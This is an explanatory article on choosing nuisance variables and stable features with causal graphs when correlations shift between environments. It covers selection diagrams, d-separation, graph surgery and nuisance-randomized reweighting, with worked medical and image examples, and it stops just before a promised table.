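# Choosing nuisance variables with causal knowledge when correlations change between environments

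## Nuisance variables, environments and causal graphs

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past examples, for guessing an unknown quantity from known ones. The rule can come to depend on a relation that holds in those examples but fails where people later use it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents a standard example as a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a model can separate the two animals quite well by labeling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". The model then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

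Arjovsky and colleagues did not train that classifier. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) traces the story back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which printed three photographs of cows with the labels that the image-recognition service ClarifAI gave them. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow by the sea were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

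*SwordBench* (2026) gives counts for CounterAnimal, a collection of animal photographs in two sets. One set shows each animal against a common background for its species, and the other shows it against an uncommon one. The table gives the counts for two of the animals.

| Set of photographs | Background | Ice bears | Prairie chickens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | snow | 125 | 0 |
| Common | green | 0 | 259 |
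| Uncommon | snow | 0 | 87 |
| Uncommon | green | 109 | 0 |

A rule that labels every picture with a snowy background "ice bear" and every picture with a green background "prairie chicken" gets all 384 pictures right in the common set and all 196 wrong in the uncommon set. The reversal is complete only because the compilers sorted the pictures by background. Outside such collections, the extent of the reversal varies.

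Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested whether trained networks behave this way in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, using Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting cut-out birds onto new backgrounds. According to *ExMap* (2024), the training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water, and 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land. A rule that uses only the background would therefore classify 95% of the training pictures correctly. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds in the test set, so the same rule would be right half the time there. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network by the ordinary method, empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes the average error over all the training data pooled together, regardless of where they came from. The network reached 97.3% accuracy on pictures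 with the same mix as the training set, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

A model's accuracy can fall even if it did not use the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that most failures of CLIP models, which match images to text, were confusions between very similar classes. Waterbirds gives better evidence of background use than most datasets, because the same kinds of bird appear on both backgrounds.

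Far larger training sets did not remove the problem, at least up to 2025. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 real images in which some element of the scene suggests a wrong answer, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. OpenAI's o3 answered 29.0% of the questions about these images correctly, compared with 85.5% on ordinary images and 40.7% for random guessing. Part of that gap arises because Yang and colleagues started from another model's mistakes when choosing the images. On newly generated images with the same misleading elements, o3 answered 50.0% correctly.

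### Outcome, features, environment, nuisance

The outcome, or label, written Y, is what a model has to predict. In the examples so far, it is the kind of animal. The model predicts Y from measurements called features, written X, which here are the pixels of the photograph. An environment is a setting, such as a hospital, a country or a year, with its own data distribution, meaning its own frequencies for every combination of values. The source is the environment or environments on which people train the model, and the target is the environment where they will use it.

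A nuisance variable, written Z, is a variable that is related to the outcome in the source but whose relation to it may change in the target. The background is the nuisance in all the animal examples. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, turn this into a formula. They consider a family of environments, indexed by D, in which

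$$p_D(y, z, x) = p(y)\; p_D(z \mid y)\; p(x \mid y, z).$$

Read from left to right, the factors describe generating a photograph by sampling an animal, then a background with probabilities that depend on the animal, and then the picture given both. Only the middle factor carries the index D, so how often cows stand on sand differs between environments, but the share of cows among the animals and the look of a cow on sand stay the same. This is a strong assumption, since real environments tend to differ in several respects at once.

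Z need not be a column in the dataset. Puli and colleagues point out that data collectors rarely record such factors, even though the factors leave traces in the features. For example, a neural network given only pixels computes an intermediate summary of them, called a representation, and uses it to make a prediction. That representation can contain the background even if nobody recorded it.

### Causal graphs and the three patterns

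Whether a relation is likely to change depends on what produces it, and people record their beliefs about that in a causal graph. Integrated Inferences' *Causal Models* describes causation as difference-making, meaning that X caused Y if Y would have been different had X been different. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) formalizes this by treating each variable as a function of its direct causes, some of which may be background factors outside the model. The causal graph has an arrow to each variable from each of its direct causes. A variable's mechanism is the process that sets its value given those causes.

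Mechanisms matter because one can change while the others stay the same. If a farmer drives a herd to the beach, this changes the process that determines where the cows stand, but not the process that determines their shape. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University contrast this kind of intervention, which produces a new population, with conditioning, which only selects part of an existing one. Picking out the beach photographs from an album is conditioning. The variables whose mechanisms differ between source and target form the shift set. A selection diagram is a causal graph with extra marks on the variables whose mechanisms are suspected to differ.

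Three small patterns are enough to read any causal graph. In a chain, one variable affects a second, which affects a third. Course notes from the University of São Paulo's *Representing Independences* use smoking, bronchitis and shortness of breath. Smoking and breathlessness go together, and if bronchitis were the only link between them, the relation would vanish among people who all have bronchitis, and likewise among people who all lack it. Conditioning on the middle variable blocks a chain. (In the notes' full example smoking has a second route to breathlessness, and that route stays open.)

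A common cause works the same way, although its arrows point outwards from the middle. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. The gap between high and low water is widest around full moon, when nights are brightest, and around new moon, when they are darkest. It is narrowest near the half moons in between. Over a month, the brightness of a night therefore helps predict the size of this gap, although the gap does not steadily grow or shrink as nights get brighter. Among nights with the same phase, the moon's phase no longer links brightness and tides.

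Conditioning on a common effect does the opposite and creates a relation between causes that had none. *Conditional Independence and d-Separation* gives the example of a cafeteria that puts out a wet-floor sign when it rains or when someone spills tea. Suppose each happens on one day in ten, independently of the other, and either is enough to bring out the sign. Out of 100 days, the sign will be out on 19 on average: nine with rain only, nine with spilled tea only, and one with both. Over all 100 days, knowing whether someone spilled tea doesn't help predict rain. Among the 19 days with the sign, it helps a lot, because it rained on all nine days without a spill and on only one of the ten with a spill. UCLA's *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice* gives the usual names for this, Berkson's paradox and "explaining away", and adds that conditioning on a consequence of the common effect does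 the same.

This third pattern is common in datasets, because every dataset is conditioned on how its examples were selected. If both the animal and the scenery influence whether a photographer keeps a picture, the two will be related in the album even if they are unrelated in the field. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls such relations sampling-induced and distinguishes them from world-induced ones, such as the tendency of waterbirds to be found near water. Sampling-induced relations can disappear when new collectors select pictures differently, even if nothing in nature has changed.

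The general rule that covers all three patterns is d-separation, which the University of Washington's *Structural Relationships and Independence* states in a few lines. Take two variables, and a set of other variables on which one conditions. A path between the two is any run of arrows that joins them, whichever way the arrows point. The set blocks a path if either of these holds:

- the path contains a chain or a common cause whose middle variable is in the set;
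- the path contains a common effect, and neither that effect nor anything downstream of it is in the set.

If the set blocks every path between the two variables, they are d-separated and therefore independent given the set in any distribution the graph can produce. An open path allows them to be dependent but doesn't guarantee it, because influences along two paths can cancel out.

In the cow example, suppose the green pixels are connected to the animal only through the background. Using only photographs taken on the same grass closes that path, so greenness carries no information about the animal within those photographs. The pixels that show horns and legs remain informative because they are connected to the animal by a path that does not run through the background.

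### What "spurious" means

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, which arises by chance or from a common cause. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the term differently. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on the subject and recorded why their authors considered a correlation bad to use. Only 12 papers relied on a causal definition. In 126 papers the reason was that the correlation does not carry over to new data, in 104 that it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that using it does harm, and in 53 that a human would not use it. Some papers fall into more than one category.

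These meanings apply to different sets of correlations. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and night-time light. Lighting up the coast would not change the tides, so the relation is non-causal and, to a statistician, spurious. But the moon produces the correlation every month, so a model that predicted the tides from night-time light might do reasonably well. If the relation is the same in source and target, night-time light is an invariant feature set for the tides, meaning a set of features given which the outcome has the same distribution in both.

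A causal relation can also change between environments. In one example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the outcome Y directly causes a feature, X₂, which equals Y plus some noise. X₂ predicts Y well in the source, but one of the environments they allow replaces the mechanism of X₂ with a constant, one million, so X₂ provides no information about Y there.

Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on what the model is for. The background is irrelevant if the aim is to sort images of birds by anatomy. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that if the aim is to sort the same images by habitat, the background becomes the relevant feature and the bird's own traits become spurious. Whether using a feature causes harm is a separate question. Bell and Wang observe that online abuse is disproportionately about minority groups. This fact is true and stable, but a toxicity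 filter that exploits it will penalize innocent mentions of those groups. Better data about the target would not settle whether that is acceptable.

From here on, "spurious" has the second of these senses, instability. A spurious correlation is a relation between features and outcome that is liable to change between environments. This is the sense that bears on whether a model will work in the target. No relation survives every imaginable change, so calling one "stable" means little unless researchers say across which environments. Even the tide example breaks down if the light sensor is put under a street lamp. Bell and Wang found that papers rarely specify the environments.

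### Why an environment is not a nuisance

A nuisance is one variable within an environment, which is a whole distribution. Two environments may differ in many variables at once. Nuisances and environments are easy to confuse because people often speak of "the hospital" or "the location" as the thing a model should ignore.

In their main experiment, Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at ten places in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures from other days at the same places and from nine new places. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar places and 41.04% at the new ones. The background is the obvious nuisance, since each camera photographs the same scene for months. When they trained and tested on pictures cropped to the animal, the error fell to 8.14% at familiar places and 19.56% at new ones, but it was still more than twice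 as high at the new places. Some scenery remains inside a crop, and the places also differed in lighting, type of camera and viewing angle. Location was the correct label for the environment, but it didn't identify which of these variables caused the extra errors.

The distinction also decides what a person can learn from a single source dataset. One dataset can be enough to name a nuisance. Sagawa and colleagues did so for Waterbirds from prior knowledge: backgrounds go with birds, anyone can count how often, and a duck remains a duck on dry land. The count shows that a relation exists, and the knowledge about ducks supplies the suspicion that it may change. What the dataset cannot show is the change itself. Puli and colleagues give the reason: any single distribution has one fixed relation between label and features. A background that matches the bird 95% of the time looks exactly the same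 in the data whether the figure elsewhere is 95% or 50%. (There is a proof that source data alone cannot settle the choice, but the intuition is already here.)

A second environment can supply the missing information. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one country where 80% of the cows in photographs stand on green pasture and another where 90% do. The difference shows that the relation between cows and pasture is unstable, provided there are enough pictures. With 100 cows from each country, the gap of ten percentage points has a standard error of about five, so it could well be due to chance. With 1,000 from each, chance is an unlikely explanation. The comparison also requires keeping the two collections separate. Arjovsky and colleagues object to the standard practice of shuffling all the data together, as the makers of the MNIST set of handwritten digits did with their different writers,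 because it destroys the information needed.

Having several environments does not guarantee that a spurious correlation can be detected either. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies the method of Arjovsky and colleagues to text, stresses that the method relies on the spurious relation varying between the training environments. If 90% of the cows stand on grass in both countries, comparing the countries gives no reason to distrust grass as a cue, so the reason has to come from prior knowledge about cows.

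## How a causal graph shows which relations may shift

When the data cannot show that a relation is unstable, people must infer it from what they know about how the data arose. A causal graph breaks that task into smaller questions. It is hard to say directly whether a model will still work at another hospital, but a doctor may well know whether that hospital prescribes a drug to the same kinds of patients. The modeler marks the answers on the graph. If the graph and the marks are right, the modeler can use d-separation to find sets of features that are safe to use.

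### Drawing and marking the graph

*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) uses a medical case that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. A model trained on hospital patients with pneumonia predicted which of them would die. It was intended for triage, the decision whether to admit a patient. The model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. This was true in the data because the hospital tended to send asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. Patients at triage have not yet received that care, so the model would wrongly rate those with asthma as low-risk.

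The first step is to list the variables, including those that nobody recorded. Here they are death, the pneumonia itself, asthma and intensive care. Intensive care belongs in the graph even though the model had no information about it, because it explains the misleading relation.

Pneumonia, asthma and intensive care each have an arrow to death, and asthma also has one to intensive care. Leaving out an arrow is also a claim, namely that one variable has no direct effect on another. Subbaswamy and colleagues write the admission policy as depending on asthma alone, which implies that staff ignored how ill a patient was. That is fine for an illustration, but a clinician would probably object to it in a real graph.

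The modeler then asks what determines each variable. Biology largely determines how likely a patient with a given illness and given care is to die, and it is much the same in two hospitals. Hospital policy, which can differ between them, determines who gets intensive care. In other problems, equipment determines some of the variables. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) attributes large differences between medical centers' scans to the scanners' vendor, calibration and mechanical configuration, and to the image acquisition protocol. It also mentions the make-up of the population, since living conditions differ between the areas that hospitals serve.

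The last step is to mark every mechanism that may differ in the target. In the pneumonia graph, the mark goes on intensive care. As an invented example, suppose 20% of asthmatic patients die on an ordinary ward and 5% in intensive care, while 10% of the other patients die. If the hospital sends 90% of its asthmatic patients to intensive care, 6.5% of them die, and asthma looks protective. If it sends 10%, 18.5% die, even though the biology is the same.

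Pearl formally defines the resulting graph, called a selection diagram. The source and target are two causal models that share one graph. The selection diagram keeps all the arrows of that graph and adds an arrow from a new node, S, to each variable in the shift set, which contains the variables whose function or distribution of background factors differs between the two models. Pearl notes that leaving a variable unmarked is also an assumption, namely that its mechanism is the same in both populations. A modeler who is unsure about a mechanism should mark it, because an unnecessary mark usually makes the model less accurate, whereas a missing one can leave an unstable relation in use.

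It also matters where exactly the mark goes. Pearl imagines a randomized trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of an exposure X on an outcome Y within groups defined by a variable Z. Researchers want the average effect in New York, where Z has a different distribution. If Z is age, they should reweight the results by New York's ages:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z).$$

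The asterisk refers to New York, and do(x) means setting X to x by intervention, as the trial did, rather than observing it. For instance, if a treatment helps 10% of younger people and 30% of older people, and older people make up 20% of the population in Los Angeles and 40% in New York, then it helps 14% of people in Los Angeles and 18% in New York.

Now let Z be language proficiency, which is correlated with age but affects neither exposure nor outcome. If the two cities have the same age distribution and differ only in how proficiency depends on age, the Los Angeles average applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error. In both cases the researchers see a difference in Z in the data, so they can't choose the right formula without knowing what produced that difference.

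Pearl calls a causal relation transportable if results from the source environment, combined with observational data from the target environment, determine it uniquely. A stable predictor must meet the stricter requirement of carrying over without any data from the target.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019) state in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* that constructing a selection diagram generally requires domain knowledge. Much of it comes from people who work in the field, such as a clinician who knows that aspirin relieves chest pain everywhere but that hospitals differ in whom they give it to. Records of data collection also help, because they show which scanner, protocol or admission rule produced each example. So do earlier failures. After the pneumonia case, a modeler has good reason to look for overlooked treatment decisions on the causal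 path between any patient characteristic and any medical outcome.

Source data can only partly determine the arrows. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under some assumptions, the independences in a dataset narrow the possible graphs to a set that fits them equally well. The modeler can then work out the safe features for each graph in the set and check whether they differ. The same approach works when two experts disagree about a mark.

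Researchers have recently begun to question language models about clinical variables too. In *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations*, Kabus, Kordtomeikel and colleagues (2026) questioned gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, about chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) and multiple sclerosis. They described three artificial patients and asked whether the third was more similar to the first or to the second. They did not ask directly for a correlation because the model might repeat a single remembered statement. All three patients had a value for one variable, such as a lung measurement, but only the third had a value for a second variable. If changing the second variable's value changes the answer, the model treats the two variables as related. The size of the change needed gives an estimate of the correlation.

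For comparison, Kabus and colleagues asked the direct question 50 times. The answers typically had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.3. For fine-particle air pollution and total lung capacity, they fell into two clusters, one positive and one negative. The patient comparisons gave narrower intervals, but partly because of their sample size. Each estimate used two versions of the question, with at least 675 answers per version on the grid that Kabus and colleagues describe. Averaging 50 direct answers would also reduce the standard error, to between 0.01 and 0.04. The clusters with opposite signs are a more serious problem for direct questions, because averaging does not fix them.

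In a second step, Kabus and colleagues described different patient populations in the prompt and looked for relations that stayed the same across them. For COPD this left three candidate causal links. One ran from smoking history to the lungs' capacity to transfer gas, which is medically plausible. The method missed the well-known link from smoking to the standard measure of airway obstruction. Kabus and colleagues stress that their estimates describe the language model, not real patients. Even an accurate correlation would not show whether biology or local policy produces the relation, which is the main question for a selection diagram. For now, the language model's answers are best treated as suggestions for an expert to check.

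### Reading off the safe features

Subbaswamy and colleagues call an estimator stable if it is independent of all the selection nodes. For a predictor that uses a set of features Z, this means

$$P(y \mid z) = P(y \mid z, s),$$

so that knowing the environment adds nothing once the features are known. (Z stands here for any set of features, not for a nuisance.) On the graph, the test is whether Z blocks every path between the marks and the outcome. If it does, Z is an invariant feature set. An open path is a warning and not a proof of instability.

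In the pneumonia graph, one path is a chain from the mark through intensive care to death, so only conditioning on intensive care blocks it. If the hospital recorded who received intensive care, then pneumonia, asthma and intensive care together form an invariant set; otherwise, no invariant set exists. Dropping asthma prevents the model from rating asthmatic patients as safer than others, but the overall death rate still depends on how many patients the hospital sends to intensive care.

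Even with good records, the value for intensive care is unavailable at triage because the decision has not yet been made. A modeler could train on all three variables and then enter "no intensive care" for every new patient. With the invented numbers above, the model would then give asthmatic patients a risk of 20% under any admission policy. This figure is useful for triage because it estimates what would happen without intensive care, but it is correct only if nothing unrecorded affects both who receives intensive care and who dies. Severity of illness could easily affect both.

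When there are no hidden common causes, a simple recipe gives the best invariant set. Kostin and colleagues state it as

$$I = \text{all features} \setminus \bigcup_{X \,\in\, \mathrm{Ch}(Y)\, \cap\, S} \mathrm{De}(X),$$

where Ch(Y) contains the variables that the outcome directly affects, S is the shift set, and De(X) is X together with everything downstream of it. In other words, the modeler starts with all the features, finds the direct effects of the outcome that carry a mark, and removes them along with their consequences. Pfister and colleagues had earlier called this set the stable blanket. Marked causes of the outcome stay in, because conditioning on a cause blocks the path from its mark.

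The recipe fails when there are hidden common causes, and there may then be no single best set. Kostin and colleagues cite a result that the number of candidate sets can reach $2^{d/4}$ for $d$ features, or 1,024 for 40 features.

### Dropping a variable or replacing its mechanism

The approach so far chooses which features to keep. Subbaswamy and colleagues call this graph pruning, and they use an example about lung cancer to show that it can discard too much. Lung cancer (Y) causes chest pain (C), and aspirin (A) relieves the pain. Smoking, which the dataset doesn't record, raises the risk of cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, because smokers are prone to heart disease. Prescribing policy differs between hospitals, so the graph marks aspirin as the variable whose relation to its causes may shift.

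Aspirin is a common effect of the mark and smoking. Conditioning on aspirin therefore opens a path from the mark through smoking to cancer. Conditioning on chest pain opens it as well, since pain is downstream of aspirin. The only invariant set is the empty one, and the pruned model gives every patient the average risk. (The stable-blanket recipe would wrongly have kept both features, as cancer does not cause aspirin use and chest pain has no mark.)

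Graph surgery keeps both features by replacing the unstable mechanism. The modeler asks what the relation between pain and cancer would be if someone had assigned each patient's aspirin use directly, instead of a doctor choosing it by local policy. This removes every arrow into aspirin, including the one from the mark. The prediction becomes

$$P(y \mid c, do(a)) = \frac{P(y)\, P(c \mid y, a)}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\, P(c \mid y', a)}.$$

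Both factors on the right come from source data, and neither involves the prescribing policy.

In another invented example, half the patients smoke, and 18% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have lung cancer, so 10% of all patients have it. Among patients on aspirin, 60% of those with cancer and 10% of those without it have chest pain. For a patient on aspirin with chest pain, graph surgery gives a probability of cancer of 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09), or 40%.

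An ordinary model that conditions on both features depends on the policy. At a hospital that prescribes aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, the true risk for such a patient is 51%. At a hospital with the opposite policy, it is 25%, but an ordinary model from the first hospital would still predict 51%. The surgery estimate stays at 40%. It is not exactly right at either hospital because it uses the effect of aspirin on pain but doesn't use the prescription as evidence about smoking. The pruned model predicts 10%, which is much less accurate than the surgery estimate at the first hospital and about equally accurate at the second.

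Surgery also works when the outcome itself is marked, a case pruning can never solve. If the frequency of cancer may change, the modeler drops P(y) from the formula and keeps only how pain depends on cancer and aspirin. In the example this gives 0.6 / 0.7, or 86%, which is what the first formula would give if half the patients had cancer. This is far too high for a hospital where 10% do, so the result is better suited to ranking patients than to telling a patient their risk.

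Hidden variables can make an interventional distribution impossible to compute from source data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give an algorithm that searches the possible surgery estimators and chooses the one with the lowest error on held-out source data. They prove that it returns only stable estimators and that, if it fails, no stable surgery estimator exists. They also prove that surgery works on every problem that pruning can solve and on some others. These guarantees assume that the graph is correct.

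In the hierarchy paper, Subbaswamy and colleagues add a third option and sort all stable distributions into three types.

| Type | Form | Effect on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(Y given Z) | blocks whole paths, including useful ones |
| Interventional | P(Y given Z and do(W)) | deletes every arrow into W |
| Counterfactual | P(Y given the values some features would have had) | can delete a single arrow |

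The third type helps when a variable has one unstable arrow and one useful stable link. Suppose a disease raises a blood marker by an amount that depends on local treatment, while the disease and the marker also share a hidden cause that works the same everywhere. Intervening on the marker removes both links. The value the marker would have had without the disease keeps the link through the hidden cause. Nobody can observe that value, so the modeler has to calculate it, which requires assumptions about the form of the equations, such as linearity. The types are nested, because any stable conditional distribution can be rewritten as an interventional one, and any stable interventional distribution as a counterfactual one.

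### A model of skin cancer with numbers

Kostin and colleagues provide an example small enough to solve by hand. The outcome Y stands for skin cancer, which they treat as a continuous quantity. It has two causes, X₁ and X₂, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + U_Y, \qquad X_3 = Y + U_3, \qquad X_4 = Y + U_4.$$

In the source, X₁, X₂ and the three noise terms U are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. In the target, which is a different patient population, the mechanisms of X₁, X₂ and X₃ each add an amount t, and the mechanism of X₄ stays the same. The shift set is therefore X₁, X₂ and X₃. For example, X₃ could be a symptom whose appearance depends on skin tone.

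The features contain three separate estimates of Y. The sum of the causes differs from Y by U_Y, the first symptom by U₃, and the second by U₄. These errors are independent and equally large, so the best linear predictor is the plain average of whichever estimates are available. The mean squared error of an average of k estimates is 1/k, so in the source it is 1 for the causes alone, 1/2 for the causes and X₄, and 1/3 for all the features.

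In the target, the first two errors do not change. The shifts in X₁ and X₂ pass through to Y in full, so the sum of the causes is still off by U_Y only. X₃, however, is now too high by t relative to Y. With all the features, the average of three estimates is too high by t/3, and the error becomes

$$\frac{1}{3} + \left(\frac{t}{3}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{t^2}{9}.$$

This equals 1/2 when t² = 3/2, or t ≈ 1.22, and it equals 1 when t² = 6, or t ≈ 2.45. The unstable model with all the features is the best of the three when t is below 1.22. Between 1.22 and 2.45, it is worse than the model that uses the causes and X₄ but better than the model that uses only the causes. Above 2.45, it is the worst. X₃ has a standard deviation of 2 in the source, so these two values of t are shifts of about 0.6 and 1.2 standard deviations.

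The same algebra gives the errors for two other feature sets, which are also in the table.

| Features | Target error | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 2 + t² | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 11.00 |
| X₁, X₂ | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X₁, X₂, X₄ | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 1/2 + t²/4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.75 |
| All | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

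A stable predictor need not be a cause. X₄ is a consequence of the disease, but its mechanism does not change, and adding it to a model that uses only the causes halves the error. The stable-blanket recipe gives the same set, because it removes only X₃, the one marked effect of Y.

A cause can also have a shifting relation to the outcome. X₁ affects Y in the same way in both populations, yet a model that uses X₁ alone has the largest errors in the table because X₂ also affects Y and also shifts. If X₂ is not among the features, the path from its mark to Y stays open. This matters in practice because datasets rarely include every cause of an outcome. Invariant causal prediction, a method for comparing environments, can select X₁ alone in this model if only X₁ differs between the source environments.

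In the row with X₁, X₂ and X₃, the modeler has marked the wrong symptom and dropped X₄. At every value of t, the error is larger than with all the features. Dropping a feature because of a mistaken graph can therefore be worse than ignoring the graph. If the experts are unsure whether X₄ shifts, using only the causes is the cautious choice. A few labeled examples from the target could help the modeler choose between the candidates.

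### When stability is worth its cost

The main argument for stable models is that they can guarantee a worst-case error even when the size of the shift is unknown. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that in linear models with Gaussian noise and all means at zero, a stable predictor has the same error in every environment. The error of an unstable predictor can grow without limit, as in the last row of the table.

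The surgery paper by Subbaswamy and colleagues has a stronger result for squared error, which is that surgery has the lowest worst-case error of any continuous predictor if two conditions hold. First, the source data must determine the interventional distribution given all the unmarked features. Second, that distribution must either equal an ordinary conditional distribution or not depend on the marked variables. The lung-cancer example does not meet the second condition, because its formula still contains aspirin. For that example, the theorems guarantee only that surgery gives the best of the relations that carry over unchanged.

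Extreme shifts may be unlikely, however, and the unstable model can then have the lower average error. Suppose that t in the skin-cancer model varies across targets with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The unstable model, which uses all the features, has an expected error of 1/3 + σ²/9, so it does better on average than the stable model whenever σ is below 1.22. Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with one unstable coefficient, which was 5 in the source. The unstable model did better on average when the coefficient's standard deviation across targets was below about 3.1, but its worst error was larger than the stable model's at every spread they tried.

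Subbaswamy and colleagues also tested this on two years of hourly bike rentals, predicting the number of rentals from the weather. They trained on one season at a time and used the other three as targets. In the target seasons, the mean squared error averaged 51 for a model with all the weather features and 58 for a model with only humidity and wind speed. The full model's errors spanned a range of 105, compared with 35 for the smaller model. The smaller, stable model was thus more predictable but usually less accurate. The researchers chose its two features using held-out data from all the seasons, including the targets, so the test shows how much accuracy was lost for stability but not whether anyone could have picked those features in advance.

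The surgery paper comes closer to such a test on the same data. It uses a guessed graph in which the season changes the mechanisms of temperature, humidity and wind speed, and it predicts each season from the other three in the same year. Surgery had a lower error than ordinary least squares in four of the eight tests, and the lowest error of all four methods in three. But in the third season of the second year, its error was 54.8, against 47.7 for least squares. Nobody knows the true graph for bike rentals, so it is unclear whether surgery did worse there because the marks were wrong or because the shift was too small to justify the loss of information.

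## Training a model not to rely on a named nuisance

Graph pruning chooses among features that each mean something on their own, such as asthma or chest pain. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021), Makar, Packer and colleagues argue that methods that select stable features do not suit images, because no single pixel is the background. Puli and colleagues point out that graph surgery needs the value of the nuisance for every new case, and that value is often available only for the training data. Modelers can instead train the model so that its predictions do not depend on the nuisance.

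### The nuisance-varying family

Puli and colleagues designed their method for the family of distributions introduced earlier, $p(y)\, p_D(z \mid y)\, p(x \mid y, z)$, which they call nuisance-varying. The relation between nuisance and outcome may weaken, vanish or reverse, and users don't have to specify in advance how much it will change.

Everything else stays fixed. Each outcome has the same frequency in every member of the family, so a hospital with twice as much pneumonia lies outside it. For a given outcome and nuisance value, the features also have the same distribution everywhere. If the nuisance is the scanner model, for example, X-rays of healthy patients taken with the same model must have the same distribution in all hospitals. Every nuisance value must also be possible with every outcome in each member of the family.

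The assumption about outcome frequencies is the easiest to relax if the modeler knows the frequencies in the target. Suppose half the training patients have pneumonia, but only 10% of the target's patients do. Weighting each sick patient by 0.2 and each healthy patient by 1.8 brings the pneumonia share in the training data to 10%, and the modeler can then apply the method as before.

### Balancing the training data

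Nuisance-randomized distillation, or NURD, has two steps. The first creates a version of the training data in which nuisance and outcome are independent. Puli and colleagues call this the nuisance-randomized distribution:

$$p_{\perp}(y, z, x) = p(y)\; p_{tr}(z)\; p(x \mid y, z),$$

where $p_{tr}$ is the source distribution. The simplest way to create it is to give each training case the weight $p(y)/p_{tr}(y \mid z)$, which is small for common combinations of outcome and nuisance and large for rare ones.

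For example, take 1,000 pictures of birds, half of them waterbirds. On each background, 90% of the pictures show the matching kind of bird.

| Background | Bird | Pictures | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | waterbird | 450 | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | 250 |
| Water | landbird | 50 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 250 |
| Land | waterbird | 50 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 250 |
| Land | landbird | 450 | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | 250 |

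In the weighted data, a rule that uses only the background is right half the time, so training no longer favors it. But 100 pictures now carry half the total weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares), the 1,000 weighted pictures are equivalent to about 360 unweighted ones.

If the nuisance Z is a label such as "water" or "land", finding the weights only requires counting. But Z can also be much richer. In their bird experiment, Puli and colleagues used the pixels around the edge of each picture, which show mostly background and need no labeling. With this Z, they had to train a model to estimate $p_{tr}(y \mid z)$, and this can go wrong in two ways.

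A flexible model may memorize the training pictures and assign a probability of 1 to every correct label. Every weight is then 0.5, so the weighting has no effect. Puli and colleagues avoid this by splitting the data into parts and computing the weights for each part with a model trained on the others. The model may also be overconfident. If it gives a 99% probability of a waterbird on water when the correct figure is 90%, the weights become 0.51 for waterbirds and 50 for landbirds. Landbirds on water then outweigh waterbirds on water by eleven to one in total, so the relation between background and bird reverses instead of disappearing.

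Puli and colleagues also describe a version that generates new examples instead of weighting existing ones. A generative model learns to produce features from an outcome and a nuisance. The modeler then draws outcomes and nuisances independently of each other and uses the model to generate features for each pair. This works only if the generated examples are realistic enough for a model trained on them to handle real ones.

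### Features that mix outcome and nuisance

Balancing is enough if each feature reflects either the outcome or the nuisance but never both. Puli and colleagues show what happens otherwise with a small family of normal distributions, indexed by a number a:

$$z = a\,y + \text{noise}, \qquad x_1 = y - z + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = y + z + \text{noise}.$$

The outcome y has mean 0 and variance 1. The noise terms are independent, with variances of 0.5 in z, 1.5 in x₁ and 0.5 in x₂. Substituting for z shows that when y rises by one unit, x₁ changes by 1 − a units and x₂ by 1 + a units. In a source with a = 1, x₂ rises by two units for each unit of y, but in a target with a = −2 it falls by one.

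Balancing makes the outcome y and the nuisance z independent, but both features still contain z. Since x₂ has less noise than x₁, the best predictor on the balanced data gives x₂ more weight, and the two contributions of z do not cancel. Both features are effects of y and z, so conditioning on them makes y and z dependent again.

The sum of the features does not have this problem, because

$$x_1 + x_2 = 2y + \text{noise}.$$

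The sum no longer contains the nuisance, so it has the same relation to the outcome in every member of the family. The table gives the mean squared errors implied by these equations for predictors fitted on unlimited data from the source with a = 1.

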